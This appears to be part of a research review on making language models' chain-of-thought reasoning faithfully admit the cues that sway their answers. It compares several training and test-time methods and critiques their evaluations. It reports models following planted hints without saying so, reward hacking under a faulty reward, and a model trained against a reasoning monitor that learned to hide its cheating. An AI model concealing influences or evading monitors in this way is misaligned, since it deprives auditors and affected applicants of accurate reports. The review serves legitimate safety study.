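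The reward can also make a model easier to sway. The simulator rarely predicts from an answer alone that a cue was responsible, so the chains with the highest weight come mostly from swayed answers. Reinforcing them trains the model both to report the influence and to follow the cue. Hase and Potts chose the weight of 5 because it kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and a higher weight could increase that rate.

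### Rewriting the reasoning to admit a cue

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had earlier used rewritten reasoning alone, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B followed a cue without mentioning it. Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, adding that the cue had changed the answer. They then trained Llama on the edited texts, which covered only two of the seven cues: a black square beside an option, and an answer inserted as if the model had already given it.

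The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a faulty reward function that rewarded the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had no preparatory training and with one they had first trained to ignore cues. The table covers the five cues left out of the preparatory training, and "silent" means the share of all responses that followed the cue without acknowledging it.

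| Preparation | Acknowledged, before reward | Silent, before reward | Acknowledged, after reward | Silent, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to admit cues | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time. The faulty reward depended only on the answer, so the model that already tended to discuss cues could still get the reward while discussing them, and it discussed them more and more often.

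The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because by the end every cue changed the answer, so a model that always reported a cue would have scored 100. A fairer measure averages the share of influential cues that the model reported and the share of non-influential cues that it correctly left out, so that guessing scores 50 per cent. On this measure, the model scored 68 per cent before the faulty reward, peaked at 77 and fell to 57 as it came to report cues almost every time. The reports also became less useful, as early ones often named the answer that the evidence supported, while later ones tended to say only that there was a hint. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the unseen cues were fairly similar to those used in training.

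Hase and Potts compared their method with an older one, fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning, on gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised $G$ by 27 points, and the older one raised it by 5. Their method also trains against bad examples and repeats the process over several rounds, which may explain the difference. The comparison is their own, and it did not include the faulty reward that the older method was designed to withstand.

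### Less swayed, or equally swayed and open about it

Training one model to ignore cues and training another to admit them solve different problems. Before the faulty reward, 1,000 questions with a cue would have swayed the first model about 25 times, and it would almost never have mentioned the cue. They would have swayed the second about 105 times, and it would have left the cue unmentioned in 60 of those cases. On these figures, an applicant and an auditor should both prefer the first model. After the faulty reward, however, the first model was the worst of the three, and its reasoning showed almost no sign that anything had changed.

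Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, made a model more open about the hints that influenced it by changing how training updates the model, without changing the reward. In their most successful version, only the chain of thought contributes directly to changes in the parameters, which discourages shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints, which it followed about as often as a model with ordinary training did. Acknowledgements of the hints became rarer over the course of ordinary training, but explicit ones stayed stable under the new method. A looser measure of acknowledgement reached about 90 per cent, but in the arithmetic test it counted any chain of thought containing the hinted number, which a model could also write while pretending to calculate it.

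An auditor needs the reports because she can't know in advance which influences remain. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This is a poor rule, but if the model reports it accurately, an auditor can see where the model will refuse too much and too little.

An applicant needs a decision that the cue didn't affect. A model's report of the cue helps them only if someone reads it and decides the case again without the cue. If a lender truthfully wrote "refused because of your religion", the reason would be accurate but the decision would still be unlawful. Karvonen and Marks's edit to a hiring model's internal representations helps applicants more directly because it changes the decisions, but it doesn't improve the model's rationales.

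### Removing whatever the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) present a method that changes a model's answer to fit its explanation in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. The method needs no training and works with black-box access. An auxiliary model lists the facts in the input. The main model gives an answer and an explanation, and the auxiliary model deletes every fact that the explanation doesn't credit. The main model then answers again from the shortened input, without seeing its first response, and the user receives only the second answer and explanation.

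The researchers measured how strongly each part of the input affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it as an influence. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation between the two rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. They also report a perfect score for acknowledging hints, but this follows from the method's design. The method deletes any hint that the first explanation doesn't credit, so an uncredited hint can't count as an influence.

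Questions about social bias, which had no planted hints, were harder. In a sample of 100 questions, the number of influential facts that Qwen3.5-27B failed to credit fell from 12 to 6. The number did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B, because the model credited different facts on different runs and each deletion exposed new ones.

Another weakness of the method is that a deleted fact can influence which other facts are kept, even if, as Luo and colleagues argue, it can't influence the final answer directly. In the loan case from the automated search, Claude Sonnet 4 cited debts and a planned holiday when it refused the Christian applicant, but cited the loan's small size relative to income when it approved the Hindu one. The method would delete religion from both files. It could also delete the income from the first and the holiday from the second, so the model might well reach the same two decisions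 again.

The method can also delete legitimate evidence. If a short explanation covers income and debt but omits a spotless repayment history, the second decision will be made without that history. If the explanation cites a false qualification hidden in a résumé, the method offers no protection, because it keeps whatever the explanation cites.

### Carrying over to other kinds of explanation

A company may want a list of reasons, a short paragraph or a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training on one style improves another. They measured the influence of each word $w$ in a text $x$ by hiding it and recording how far the probability of the model's label $\hat{y}$ fell:

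$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Explanations built from the most influential word came in three styles. The model had to name the word, repeat the text with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the label would change. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the label.

Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu-2, an open model, raised its pass rate on judging the sentiment of tweets from 14 to 26 per cent for naming, 11 to 20 per cent for blanking and 30 to 60 per cent for replacing. Training in one style generally improved the others. Gains on new tasks were smaller and appeared reliably only for naming, where a model trained on sentiment improved by 7 points on sentence logic and 4 on news topics.

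Most of the trained explanations still failed when the model had to name or blank out a word, partly because a single word often doesn't decide the label. Even the training examples constructed for naming passed only about 30 per cent of the time. All three styles also depend on finding the same word, which makes the transfer between them less surprising. Doi and colleagues did not test chains of thought or longer rationales, so their result gives little reason to expect that a model trained to admit hints in its chain of thought will also admit them in a letter to an applicant.

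### Does the answer depend on the text?

Training can change what a model writes without changing how it decides. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) use the term "causal bypass" for cases where an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning written before it. According to their abstract, penalising unfaithful reasoning produced only surface compliance, but the methods section describes no training or penalty. The researchers instead told the model in the prompt that an auditor was watching and asked it to show any thoughts about evaluation or manipulation. The model's score on a 100-point scale for such language rose by 5 points on average, which mostly shows that it followed the prompt.

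The causal test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and eight short problems whose reasoning the researchers had written themselves. They replaced the model's internal activations over the reasoning with activations from a prompt without reasoning. If this lowers the log-probability of the answer by $\Delta_{\text{text}}$, and the same operation on randomly chosen other words lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{control}}$, the influence of the reasoning is

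$$\frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{text}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{text}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}$$

Drops of 3 and 1 would give 0.5. Four of the eight problems scored 0, and the highest score was 0.56.

This is weak evidence. Two of the four zeros came from asking which country has Paris as its capital, which takes no reasoning. The reported probability of "France" is also oddly low, at about 5 in a million right after text stating that Paris is the capital of France. The published prompts already end with the final answer, so the test may have measured how likely the model was to repeat it. In Zaman and Srivastava's mediation tests, also on small models, reasoning written under a cue often did affect the answer.

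An experiment cited by Turpin and colleagues provides better evidence about penalties. Baker and colleagues trained a model hard against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its cheating rather than stop.

A trained report could still be useful if the model bypasses it when deciding. If a model writes that it is deferring to the professor, and removing the professor changes the answer, the auditor has learned what influenced the answer, even if that sentence played no part in the decision. But a report that has no connection to the decision may fail on a new kind of cue. Jia and colleagues tested for this connection in a 1-billion-parameter model by changing the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning. As ordinary training progressed, the answer depended more on the number in the prompt. With three of their four methods, the number in the reasoning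 affected the answer about as much as the number in the prompt, or more.

### No test against an opponent

None of these methods was tested against someone choosing cues to defeat it. Hase and Potts say their cues are somewhat artificial and not tied to a specific threat. The faulty reward in Turpin and colleagues' experiment encouraged the model to follow cues but gave it no incentive to conceal them. One of Jia and colleagues' methods has "adversarial" in its name, but the word refers to small perturbations added to the model's activations during training. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues leave adversarial tests to future work, and Luo and colleagues used existing hints and bias questions.

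Unseen cues are a poor substitute, because researchers average over them and an opponent would pick the best one. Suppose six cues sway a model equally often, and it acknowledges five of them 95 per cent of the time and the sixth never. The average is 79 per cent, but a broker who tries all six on the model and keeps the sixth faces a rate of 0. A realistic test would let the opponent query the finished model, search for cues that work silently, and report the worst one found:

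$$\max_{c}\; \text{influence}(c) \times \left(1 - \text{acknowledgement}(c)\right)$$

For Counterfactual Simulation Training, the search could start with cues worded as objections, where the published results already show a weakness.
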